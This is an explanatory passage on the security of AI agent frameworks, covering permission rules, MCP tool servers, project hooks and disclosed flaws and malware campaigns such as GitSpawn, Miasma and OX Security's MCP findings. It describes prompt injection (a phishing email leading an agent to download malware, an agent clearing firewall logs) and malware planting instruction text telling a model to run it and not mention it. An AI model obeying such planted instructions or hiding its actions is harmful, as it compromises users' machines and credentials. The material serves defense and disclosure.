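# Security of AI agent frameworks: configuration files, tools and permissions

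## How an agent framework decides what an agent may do

An AI agent framework is software that lets a language model act on a computer by reading files, querying databases, running commands or sending messages. A language model alone only produces text. The framework assembles the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model requests and applies the permissions that limit those actions. An agent is a model running in a loop inside such a framework, where it chooses an action, receives the result and continues. Some vendors call the framework a harness. Examples include the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, as well as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their mail, calendars and chat accounts.

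Configuration files, tool connections and permissions largely determine what an agent may do. Since 2025, researchers have published many flaws in which one of these gave an outsider control of a machine or the use of someone else's access, sometimes with no error in the application's own code. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 security advisories against OpenClaw alone between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They write that code determines behavior in a conventional application, whereas in an agent framework the model's output is a "control signal" that triggers commands, file changes and messages. Anyone who can influence what the model reads may therefore influence what the machine does.

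### The tool-call loop

A tool is a function the framework offers the model, such as reading a file or running a command. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a tool with particular parameters. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's loop as an algorithm. The framework waits for an event, such as a user's message or a scheduled trigger. It then builds a system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's input, from the agent's identity files, its relevant memory, the descriptions of its tools and skills, and the session state. The system prompt and the user's message become the first two entries in a message list.

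The framework sends the whole list to the model and appends the model's answer. If the answer contains a tool call, the framework parses it, runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer list back to the model. The cycle ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the framework reaches a maximum number of steps.

The model therefore never runs anything itself; the framework does, and it can check each request first. The message list is a weaker point, because it holds the user's request, the vendor's instructions and the contents of any file or web page the agent has opened as text in one sequence. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context.

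This arrangement makes prompt injection possible, where text the model reads leads it to follow an outsider's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six government cyber security agencies, describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker only needs to be able to send the agent email.

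### Tools from other programs

An agent framework comes with some built-in tools and gets others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard for these connections. MCP's main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of its July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

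According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the agent application. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools. When the model requests a tool, the client turns the request into a protocol message, the server matches it to the right function, and the result returns through the client to the message list.

The host is mainly responsible for security. It obtains the user's consent, decides which connections to permit and keeps the full conversation, so that a server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host's developers must implement these protections because "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level," according to the protocol's own documentation, which the NSA quotes.

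A server may run on the user's machine or elsewhere, and Model Context Protocol (2026) defines a standard transport for each case. With the local transport, STDIO, the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it through standard input and output. Connecting to a local server therefore starts a program, ordinarily with all the rights of the user who started the agent. The network transport, Streamable HTTP, sends each message as a web request to a server that is already running. The server's code then stays off the user's machine, but the server often holds a token for one of the user's online accounts and acts through that account. Since July 2026, each request is self-contained and carries the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can permit or refuse calls by tool.

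### Permission rules and the sandbox

Before running a tool call, the framework checks it against its permission rules. In Claude Code, each rule names a tool, optionally with a pattern that the call's parameters must match, and determines whether to deny the call, ask the user or allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

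When a call matches no rule, the framework applies the permission mode, the session's general policy on when to ask the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In Manual mode, the framework asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most of these actions in the user's place. Another mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines, skips nearly all checks.

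The framework enforces these rules regardless of what the model has read. An instruction file that tells the model never to touch the production database changes what the model is likely to attempt, but not what the framework will run. Pirch and colleagues make the same distinction for OpenClaw and related systems, where security guidance in text files takes effect only through the model and later text can override it.

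A sandbox is an isolated environment, usually enforced by the operating system, that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. It restricts an action while it is running, whereas permission rules determine whether the action may run and whether someone has to approve it. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes both layers, with a sandbox that typically confines the agent to the current workspace and an approval policy for actions that need a person's consent. The confinement may be looser in practice. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's own Codex users, warned in April 2026 that the agent could read almost any file on the computer regardless of configuration.

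### The kinds of configuration and who writes them

A configuration file sets an agent's instructions, tools, permissions, environment or automatic actions. The main kinds differ in what they do and who can write them.

| Kind | What it does | Who can write it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Instruction files | Add standing guidance in ordinary language to the model's input | Users and project contributors; the vendor writes the built-in system prompt; the agent writes its own memory notes |
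| Settings | Set permission rules, the starting mode and other behavior | Administrators, users and project contributors; the framework adds approvals the user gives |
| Hooks | Make the framework run a command at a set event, such as the start of a session | Administrators, users and project contributors |
| Tool-server definitions | Name the MCP servers to start or contact | Users and project contributors |
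| Skills | Add an ability through packaged instructions, often with scripts | Third-party authors, project contributors and users |
| Environment values | Set variables that the framework and its commands read | Users, in their own shell; anyone who can write a settings file |

Several of these contain or start programs. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, a guide for users of its code editor, lists MCP servers, skills and hooks among the additions that can include code that runs in the user's environment. Someone reviewing a shared repository may read the source code carefully but only glance at a settings file, although both can cause a program to run.

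When two files set the same option, the framework needs an order of precedence. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives five levels for Claude Code, from highest to lowest: settings that an organization's administrator deploys, command-line options, the user's private file for one project, the project's shared file, and the user's general file for all projects. A contributor's choice in the shared project file therefore overrides the developer's general preference, unless the developer sets the option again for that project. Claude Code instead merges permission lists from every level, so each file can add entries but cannot remove those from another file.

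Vendors restrict what a project's configuration file can do. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads a project's configuration only after the user has trusted the project. Project hooks also require this trust, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, but the user's own hooks do not. Claude Code ignores a shared project setting that would start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips checks. The restriction on the mode that skips checks is fairly recent. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file could start a session in that mode.

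An agent can also write some of the files it loads. Claude Code saves notes for itself as it works, and at the start of each session it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first. Claude Code's settings folder is a protected path, so edits to it normally need approval from the user or the classifier.

### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a developer downloads a shared JavaScript repository and asks Claude Code, in Manual mode, to fix a failing test, and no one involved is malicious. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this task to illustrate the loop.

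The developer starts the agent in the repository's folder, where other contributors have written an instruction file, a settings file and a tool-server definition. The agent uses some of this configuration only after the developer grants project trust, the user's one-time decision to let an agent load and act on the settings in a folder. Everything afterwards runs under the developer's account.

The framework now assembles the model's input, which includes the contributors' instruction file, the agent's saved notes, short descriptions of the available skills and the developer's request. The model responds with a tool call to run the test suite. No rule covers the command yet, so the framework shows it to the developer, who can approve it once, approve it permanently, switch to auto mode or refuse. The developer approves it permanently, and the framework saves an allow rule in the developer's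 private settings file for that project.

The approved command, `npm test`, is only a name for a script defined in the project's package file, which the contributors wrote. The script runs under the developer's account and can access any files and credentials that account can reach.

The test fails, and the framework adds its error output to the message list. The model searches for the relevant source files and reads them. Reading inside the project needs no approval in any mode, and only the developer's own file permissions and any deny rule limit it. From this point on, the model's decisions depend partly on text that strangers may have written.

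Next the model requests an edit. In manual mode, the framework prompts the developer, whose approval of edits can last at most until the session ends. When the model then runs the tests again, the saved rule matches, so the framework doesn't prompt the developer. The rule will also apply in later sessions anywhere in that repository.

In auto mode, the developer might see no prompt after the initial trust decision. The framework would approve the edit because it is in the working folder, and the classifier would check the test command. Auto has been the default mode for terminal and VS Code sessions since version 2.1.283, so this is now what usually happens for people who have not changed their settings.

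An agent's authority can also come from outside the laptop. If the developer has connected an MCP server for an online issue tracker, the model may use it to request the bug report behind the test. The framework's rules determine whether the request is sent. The server can then read or change whatever its access token allows, and the developer may have supplied that token months earlier for another purpose.

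### Terms for what can go wrong

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties with different levels of trust in each other, so a program has to check what comes through. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* lists the workspace as one such boundary in VS Code, which disables agents in a folder until the user trusts it. One decision can cover several boundaries, such as a workspace and its MCP configuration. Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-type agents, the model, tools, memory and file access all operate inside a single zone of trust, which leaves few internal points at which to stop a bad request.

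Remote code execution (RCE) is an outsider's ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. An agent runs commands by design, such as the developer's `npm test`. The flaw arises when an outsider can choose the command without the user's informed consent. The NSA cites a case in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers under development. It accepted unverified input, so a crafted message could trigger RCE. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

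That fault has the identifier CVE-2025-49596. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, with a number that identifies one flaw. The catalogue does not include every problem. Pirch and colleagues found just over 100 CVEs for OpenClaw at roughly the time Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories.

Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or higher are critical. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user must first do something, and how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attack that works only after someone opens a folder scores lower than the same attack without that step. The basic score does not measure how many people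 run the software or whether anyone has attacked it.

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to do something that it is authorized to do but they are not. The six agencies describe an agent with broad write access for installing software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the employee's permissions do. Prompt injection can produce the same result when the request comes from a document instead of an employee. The logs show a trusted agent doing something it was allowed to do, which delays detection.

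### Three routes to harm

The repository with the failing test also shows how the main groups of flaws differ. One group involves settings that run code. A hook or a tool-server definition in the repository names a program, and the framework may start that program as the session opens, before the model has produced any output, so the attack does not depend on deceiving the model. Tool servers and skills that the user installs from elsewhere can bring in code in a similar way.

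Tool parameters can also be run as code. For example, a model might call a tool to search the project's files for a phrase. If the framework builds a command from that phrase without keeping it as plain data, anyone who can influence the phrase can influence the command. The flaw is in how the framework handles the call, and a permission prompt that describes the action as a search gives the user little warning.

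Permissions broader than a task requires can cause harm even when every program works as intended. An agent fixing one test needs access to one repository, but it can do anything its process can do, including through any credentials it can reach. The NSA describes users giving the GitHub MCP server blanket access to act for them. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones without the user's knowledge.

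## Project settings that run code when a folder is opened

Software teams often keep an agent's settings in the same repository as the code, so that the agent behaves the same way for everyone on the project. A new colleague who copies the repository gets the team's permission rules, tool servers and hooks without manual setup. *Caught in the Hook* (2026), by Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point, lists common uses of hooks in Claude Code, such as formatting each file after an edit, alerting the agent when its code breaks the team's conventions, and blocking changes to production files. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* recommends hooks for actions that must always happen, because the framework runs them itself rather than leaving them to the model.

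Other vendors have adopted the same arrangement. According to GitHub's *Hooks reference*, the command-line version of Copilot loads hooks from the repository and combines them with those of the administrator, the user and any plugins. Codex also runs every matching hook it finds, and according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a file with higher precedence does not replace the hooks in a lower one. A developer's own hooks therefore do not replace one that a colleague has added to the project.

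Anyone who can commit to the repository can edit these files, and a command they add may run on each colleague's machine under that colleague's account. Donenfeld and Vanunu write that an attacker could include such a change beside ordinary code in a pull request (a proposed change to a project), publish a useful-looking project and wait for developers to find it, or take over an employee's account and edit a company's internal repositories. They add that reviewers may miss the change because developers tend to regard project settings as metadata.

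Project trust is the main protection. Most of the published flaws involve commands that ran before the user answered the trust prompt, or that the user unknowingly permitted by answering it.

### Three flaws in Claude Code

Check Point reported three flaws to Anthropic between July and October 2025, and Anthropic fixed all of them before Check Point published its account on February 25, 2026.

One flaw involved hooks. The researchers added a hook to a project's settings to open the calculator at the start of a session. The trust prompt said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission," and Claude Code did ask before running ordinary shell commands, so they expected it to ask about the hook too. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the trust prompt. An attacker could have used any other command, and the session would have looked normal to the user. Anthropic's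 fix was to show a more explicit warning when someone opens a project with untrusted settings, but users still accepted everything with a single answer.

Check Point saw in the new warning that a project's tool servers could run commands, and next looked for a way to run those commands without the user's consent. It found one, which became CVE-2025-59536. A project could define MCP servers in one file and approve them in advance in another, so that team members didn't each have to approve them by hand. Claude Code started these servers before the user had answered the trust prompt. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered prompt. Since Anthropic's fix, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before starting any project server, even one that the project's settings approve in advance.

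The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, the secret that identifies a customer's account in requests to Anthropic's models. Project settings can include environment variables, one of which sets the address where Claude Code sends its requests. During startup, Claude Code sent several requests containing the key before the user had answered the trust prompt. A project that changed the address could therefore send the key to an attacker's server without running any of the attacker's code on the user's machine.

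Someone with the key could run models at the owner's expense. They could also read, delete and add files in the owner's workspace, a storage area that several developers may share. The researchers confirmed this file access in a workspace of their own. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Anthropic fixed the flaw by holding back all requests until the user accepts the trust prompt. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, instead describes a fix in version 2.0.65 that stopped project files from setting the address at all. If the fix only delayed requests, a project could still redirect them after the user accepted the prompt.

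*Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026), a summary by Thailand's national computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, rates the severity of the two flaws that ran commands at 8.7 each and the exposed key at 5.3. Yet Donenfeld and Vanunu think the exposed key could do a team more damage, since it may give access to everyone's shared files, while the other flaws compromised one developer's machine. The hook flaw never received a CVE, as TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* reported. Anthropic published an advisory for it on GitHub, which a company tracking only CVE entries would have missed.

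### Commands that ran before the trust prompt in other agents

Researchers found the same kind of mistake in other agents during 2026. Manifold Security, another security company, discovered that Cursor's command-line agent let a copied repository run commands before asking the user whether to trust it. The commands ran outside the sandbox even when the user had turned it on. The flaw was in a feature that gives the agent a separate working copy of the project. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor fixed the behavior but closed the report as "informative," its label for reports with no security impact, and published no advisory. Users therefore had no official notice that older versions were unsafe.

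In September, Manifold disclosed eight related flaws in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. Git, the program that records a project's history, keeps settings in a hidden folder inside the repository, and one performance setting can name a helper command. Coding agents call Git in the background to find out which branch they are on and which files have changed. In the affected agents, Git ran whatever command the repository's settings named. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the command ran with the user's full rights, outside the agent's sandbox and with no approval prompt. In Claude Code and an agent called Hermes, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust prompt.

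The attack works only if the victim receives the project as a set of files with the hidden folder intact, for example in an archive, on a USB stick or through a shared drive. An ordinary clone, the usual way to copy a repository from a site such as GitHub, does not copy that folder's settings.

The makers of Claude Code, Cursor and the open-source agent goose released fixes. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same class of flaw in Codex. It had already fixed the command-line version in release 0.131.0. When Manifold tested again on September 1, 2026, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a separate review command in Claude Code were still vulnerable.

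Anthropic fixed part of this problem in November 2025, when version 2.0.34 of Claude Code stopped calling Git before the user accepted the trust prompt, but Manifold found the earlier behavior again in a version from June 2026. A framework runs many steps at startup to collect information for the model, and a developer who adds or moves one can make a project's command run before the prompt again without changing the trust feature. The Hacker News mentions similar trust-prompt bypasses, not involving AI agents, in older versions of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors.

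### Between the trust decision and the first prompt

Fixing the startup order does not limit what a project may do once the user has accepted it. *Before the first prompt*, published by Datadog Security Labs in August 2026, examined the period between that acceptance and the user's first request to the agent. Hooks had drawn much of the attention, so the researchers tested whether a project could get the same result without one.

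Researchers used project settings to run code when a folder was opened in both agents they examined, Codex and Claude Code. In Codex, they defined a local MCP server in the project's settings. Codex started the server as soon as the trusted project opened, although neither the user nor the model had asked for any of the server's tools. In Claude Code, they used environment values in the project's settings to affect which program ran when Claude Code automatically called Git, so a program stored in the repository ran instead. In both tests, the code ran before the model had produced a response, and the user saw no request to approve a command.

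The Claude Code result is hard to prevent by forbidding specific environment values. Datadog Security Labs point out that any program can treat an environment value as an instruction about what to load or run, so a list of well-known dangerous values will always be incomplete. Commands can also come from skills, editor tasks and the files that describe a development container, a ready-made environment for working on a project.

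Codex has a second control that applies only to hooks. Before a hook can run, the user has to review and trust its definition. Codex then records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that definition. If the definition later changes, the hash no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI added this control in stages during 2026. Version 0.122.0 stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks, version 0.129.0 began to check each hook's exact definition, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup.

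The hash check covers hooks that are added or changed after the user has trusted a folder. A developer may trust a project in March and download a colleague's new hook in June without seeing another trust prompt. The check keeps that hook inactive until the developer has looked at it. It also covers hooks from plugins and from the user's own settings, but not those that an administrator deploys, which Codex treats as trusted by company policy. Administrators can also permit only their own hooks.

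The fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. Most useful hooks run a script stored in another file, and the check does not examine that file's contents. A developer who approves a hook that runs the project's formatting script has in effect approved later versions of the script too. The check also does not apply to project tool servers, as the Codex test showed. Claude Code had no comparable review for hooks when Datadog Security Labs ran the tests.

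### What a user agrees to by trusting a project

Anthropic considers it intended behavior for a project's code to run after the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI had reported that a project could define a tool server, approve it through its own settings and have it start as soon as the user accepted the prompt. Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks that a product is meant to withstand, reasoning that a user who accepts the prompt consents to the project's entire configuration. CVE-2025-59536, by contrast, was a vulnerability because a tool server started before the user answered the prompt.

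This is partly reasonable, because even `npm test` runs whatever script the contributors wrote. Anyone who builds or tests a project has to trust them to some extent, with or without an agent, and a framework that never ran project code would be of little use for programming.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users do not know what they are agreeing to. It tested Claude Code 2.1.129, where the prompt read "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and described the agent as able to read, edit and execute files "here." The prompt did not mention tool servers, which can reach files far outside the folder. Versions before 2.1 had displayed an explicit warning about project tool servers and let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. Anthropic had thus removed the kind of warning it gave users in response to Check Point's first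 report.

A more informative prompt is feasible, because competing products have one. Adversa AI compared four command-line agents. All four made acceptance the default answer and started a project's tool servers once the user accepted. Google's Gemini CLI warned about the servers and listed them by name. Cursor's agent warned about them but did not list them. The prompts in Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot did not mention them.

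Adversa AI also argued that Claude Code's warnings did not match the risks. Claude Code showed a separate red warning, with refusal as the default, when a project setting tried to switch off permission checks, but not when a setting approved the project's own tool servers, even though those servers start without any action by the model. Anthropic replied that the two settings concern different surfaces and that the separate warning is an extra layer of protection on one of them.

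Vendors tell developers to open only projects they trust, but Datadog Security Labs points out that developers often have no way to decide whether to trust a project. Better wording in the trust prompt would not solve this problem. A reviewer has to check every hook, server, environment value and ordinary script, because an attack could be hidden in any of them. People may also open an unfamiliar repository in an agent to have it explained, and they then have to answer the trust prompt before they have learned anything about the project.

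Both companies sell security products, and neither measured how people respond to these prompts. Adversa AI's claim that developers click through them dozens of times a week is plausible but not based on an experiment. The two sides agree on what the software does and disagree mostly about who is responsible. The user or employer has to inspect the project first if acceptance counts as consent, but the vendor has to limit what one acceptance can start if users cannot give informed consent.

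The vendor's argument is weakest where nobody is present to consent. Many companies run agents on build servers, which automatically test each proposed change to a project. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official software for running Claude Code on GitHub's build servers displayed no trust prompt and enabled the project's tool servers automatically. When Adversa AI tested this on its own repository, a tool server defined in a proposed change collected the build machine's environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted. On a real build server, those variables often include passwords for publishing software.

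### Attacks that planted agent settings

Criminals were already tricking developers into trusting malicious projects before these tests. In the Contagious Interview campaign, which Microsoft described and Datadog Security Labs cites, fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust a project for a supposed job interview. Visual Studio Code then ran a task defined in the project. The attack didn't need an AI agent, but agents that load project settings give attackers more places to use the same trick.

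In May 2026, an attack aimed at Claude Code appeared on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, describes three packages from one account. Each contained a malicious program and a Claude Code settings file that registered the program as a hook to run when a session started. The program also ran once during installation. It collected environment variables and files from the user's home directory and sent them to the attacker's server. The package named in the entry imitated a genuine login library and included a working copy of it.

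SafeDep, a company that monitors package registries, investigated the same attack first-hand. Its *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* identifies five packages that two accounts published within an hour, all containing the same program. Its *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* (2026) dates the discovery to May 13, the day the public entry appeared. Google's open-source security team later attributed the package in that entry to a larger campaign, IronWorm, which stole developers' credentials and used them to publish more infected packages.

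The two accounts agree on how the attack worked, but neither reports how many sessions the hook ran in. SafeDep advises victims to look for the planted settings in the installed package's folder, and warns that the hook can survive removal of the package if someone has copied the settings file to the top of the project. The program that ran during installation did not depend on these settings, so for most victims the hook probably gave the attacker a second chance to run code.

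Later malware placed the settings where agents would certainly load them. These attacks used worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, in these cases by using stolen credentials to infect the victim's other packages and repositories. One worm spread in May from TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries, to packages from Mistral AI and UiPath. According to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026), it wrote a copy of itself and a hook into Claude Code's project settings, and it also added a task for Visual Studio Code. Uninstalling the infected package would leave both the hook and the task in place.

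*Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026), by the security company Tenable, analyzes a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud and a variant, Miasma. It describes a component that searched the developer's home directory for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor, Codex and other tools. In agents that support hooks, the component added its own hook and left the developer's existing ones working, so nothing appeared to break. Where a tool relied on instruction files, it inserted text telling the model to run the malware and not mention it. The hook is more dependable because it works whether or not the model obeys.

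Settings in the home directory belong to the user, so a trust prompt about a project's folder offers little protection against them. Codex's review of hook definitions is more relevant because it also covers the user's own hooks. But by then the malware has already run once and could have stolen anything the user's account can access, and the planted hook lets it run again at every session.

Miasma also spread directly through source repositories. On June 3, 2026, an attacker added a change to mantine-datatable, a JavaScript component, and to four related repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that the change was titled as a routine dependency update but updated no dependencies. It contained a large malicious program and settings that would start the program through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code or the project's test script.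 If a developer had permanently approved `npm test`, as in the earlier example, the agent could therefore have started the malware without asking.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines the same change and reports that five of the six files in it existed only to start the sixth. The program looked for credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub. SafeDep first counted 121 affected repositories. Its *Miasma Worm* reports that when SafeDep searched again on June 11, the malware was still present in 123 repositories belonging to 56 accounts. Almost all the repositories that had been cleaned belonged to organizations with security teams, such as Microsoft.

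These are counts of infected repositories. The number of developers who opened one in an agent is unknown. SafeDep states in its follow-up that opening an infected project was enough to run the malware "with no further interaction," but explains in its earlier article that most of these tools first require a trust decision. The threat-intelligence company Dataminr independently confirmed planted settings for Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini in a June 5 wave. It also examined source code published as Miasma's, which could target 15 tools, 13 of them coding agents.

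### Reviewing settings and opening unfamiliar projects

The most direct remedy within a team is to review agent settings as carefully as code. Tenable recommends that a repository require a second person's approval for any change to agent settings, hooks or instruction files, as many teams already do for the files that control their build servers. It also suggests recording a hash of each of these files and checking it before an automated agent starts work, so that an unexpected change stops the job. A reviewer of the Miasma change would have had reason to ask why a dependency update was adding startup commands for four developer tools. The approval requirement must apply to everyone who can write to the repository, because otherwise an attacker with a stolen account could skip the review.

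Anyone reviewing settings also has to read the files they refer to, such as a script that a hook runs, and check later changes to those files. Datadog Security Labs publishes a search that finds common startup settings, but describes its results as places to investigate and warns that an empty result does not mean a project is safe. Reviewing the repository also misses two of the cases above, because the Git settings in GitSpawn are not part of the files that a team commits, and the worms that Tenable studied changed files in the developer's home directory. Making a fresh clone from the hosting site, instead of opening someone's archive, avoids the Git problem.

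Administrators can prevent project files from controlling some settings. Adversa AI recommends using Claude Code's administrator-level settings, which override all other settings files, to turn off automatic approval of project tool servers or restrict it to a list of known names. Individual developers can do the same on their own machines. For build servers, Adversa AI recommends running an agent only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and keeping production credentials off any machine where an agent handles changes proposed by strangers.

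Datadog Security Labs advises treating the decision to trust an unfamiliar project like the decision to run its setup script. Someone who would not run that script on their own computer should open the project in a disposable environment, such as a virtual machine or a temporary cloud workspace that they delete afterwards. That environment should contain no sensitive credentials, since most of the malware described here was built to steal them. The whole agent framework has to run inside it, because an agent's built-in sandbox restricts only the commands that the model requests. In the GitSpawn and Cursor cases, the framework itself started the project's command outside that sandbox.

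## Tool servers and skills that bring their own code

Users also deliberately add outside code to an agent when they install tool servers and skills from a vendor's site, a public marketplace or a colleague's link. Some web applications let users add a tool server through a form. The framework then runs that code, so safety depends on who chose it and who checked it.

### What a local server definition does

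Connecting to a local MCP server starts the program named in its definition, with any arguments and environment values the definition supplies. MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to an application, start this program even if it is not an MCP server, as the security company OX Security points out in a technical companion to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. In that case the SDK returns an error, but the program has already run.

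This is harmless when the machine's owner writes the definition, because the owner could start the same program from a terminal. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, the protocol's designers originally had this case in mind, with one application, such as Claude Desktop, communicating with a process on the same computer.

Letting an outsider write or change the definition is dangerous because it lets them run a program on someone else's machine. A web form for adding a local tool server is therefore as sensitive as a command line on the computer that hosts the website, although it may look like any other settings page.

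### Products that let outsiders write the definition

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that many products had such a form or an equivalent. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the research began when the researchers found that GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users configure their own tool server, and that any command they entered ran on the computer hosting the agent. The researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, a company whose libraries many agent developers use, then traced the behavior to MCP's official code.

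They then examined other products that passed user-supplied definitions to the same code. Each product handled definitions differently, so they had to analyze and test each one individually. They reported their findings to the makers in more than 30 disclosures. They also ran commands on six live services with paying customers, so the problem was not limited to test installations.

OX Security sorts the flaws into four families. In its main report, the fourth is malicious servers in public marketplaces, but in the later, more detailed *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, it is web services that accepted local definitions although their interfaces did not offer the option. The table uses the advisory's grouping.

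| Who could alter the definition | Examples | Why the product allowed it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anyone who could reach the settings page, with or without an account | GPT Researcher, LangFlow, LiteLLM, Bisheng | The application started any program a visitor or user entered |
| Users of an application that permitted only certain programs | Flowise, Upsonic | The restriction on programs did not sufficiently limit what those programs could do |
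| Someone whose text an agent reads | Windsurf | The agent could edit its own tool-server settings |
| Anyone who could send requests to a service that displayed no option for local servers | DocsGPT, Letta | The web page omitted the option, but the software behind it still accepted local definitions |

Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, required users to log in but let anyone register, so the login did not keep strangers out. LangFlow, IBM's open-source tool for building agents, required no login, and OX Security found more than 915 copies of it reachable from the internet. The researchers reported the flaw on January 11, 2026, to LangFlow's maintainers, who acknowledged it directly on March 18.

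According to the advisory, if someone running GPT Researcher on their own computer visited a malicious web page, the page could run commands on that computer. So a program with an unprotected web interface can be open to outsiders even when only one person uses it.

### How LiteLLM fixed its version

LiteLLM is a gateway that companies place between their applications and the models of different vendors. Users with permission to create MCP servers could name a program in a server's definition, and LiteLLM would run it on the gateway's machine. This flaw is CVE-2026-30623. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), explains that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM API key, so the threat came from a company's own users or anyone who had stolen a key.

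LiteLLM now rejects a request containing a local definition unless the program it names is on a short list of those commonly used to launch MCP servers. The company running the gateway can extend this list. LiteLLM also checks definitions again just before starting the server, to catch any saved before the upgrade that break the new rule.

LiteLLM also used to let users test a server before saving it, which started the program without leaving a saved definition behind. Only administrators can now run these tests. This restriction matters at least as much as the list of programs, because an administrator already controls the gateway and gains little by misusing the test. Version 1.83.7 was the first stable release with the fix.

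INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 and a publication date of July 15, three months after the fix. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring company, reproduces scoring details that assume an attacker needs no privileges. This assumption contradicts LiteLLM's statement about the API key.

CVE-2026-42271 covers another flaw with the same root cause and fix. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026) dates its disclosure to April 20 and marks it as attacked. According to a post that Intruder reproduces, the US government added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June.

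### Confirmed flaws and estimated exposure

OX Security's main report and its advisory list different numbers of CVEs. The report's table covers ten products but has only nine distinct CVE numbers, because it gives Bisheng's number to Jaaz as well. The advisory corrects this and lists 12 CVEs for flaws that OX Security reported itself, plus five for flaws with the same underlying cause that other researchers had found, including the one in MCP Inspector. It also lists five products that had no CVE number: LangFlow, Letta and three that OX Security has not named.

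These entries concern specific products, so anyone responsible for one can check its version. The estimates of total exposure are much less certain. OX Security estimates more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but its report gives no calculation for the 200,000 figure. Another of its pages, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, has 150 million in the title but 50 million in the text.

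Even an accurate download count would not show how many machines are vulnerable. Build servers may download the same library many times a day, and an application that uses MCP's SDK is at risk only if an outsider can influence a definition. The figure of 915 LangFlow installations is smaller but more useful because all of them ran a product with a known flaw, although some may have had other protection in front of them.

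### Whether MCP's shared software should prevent this

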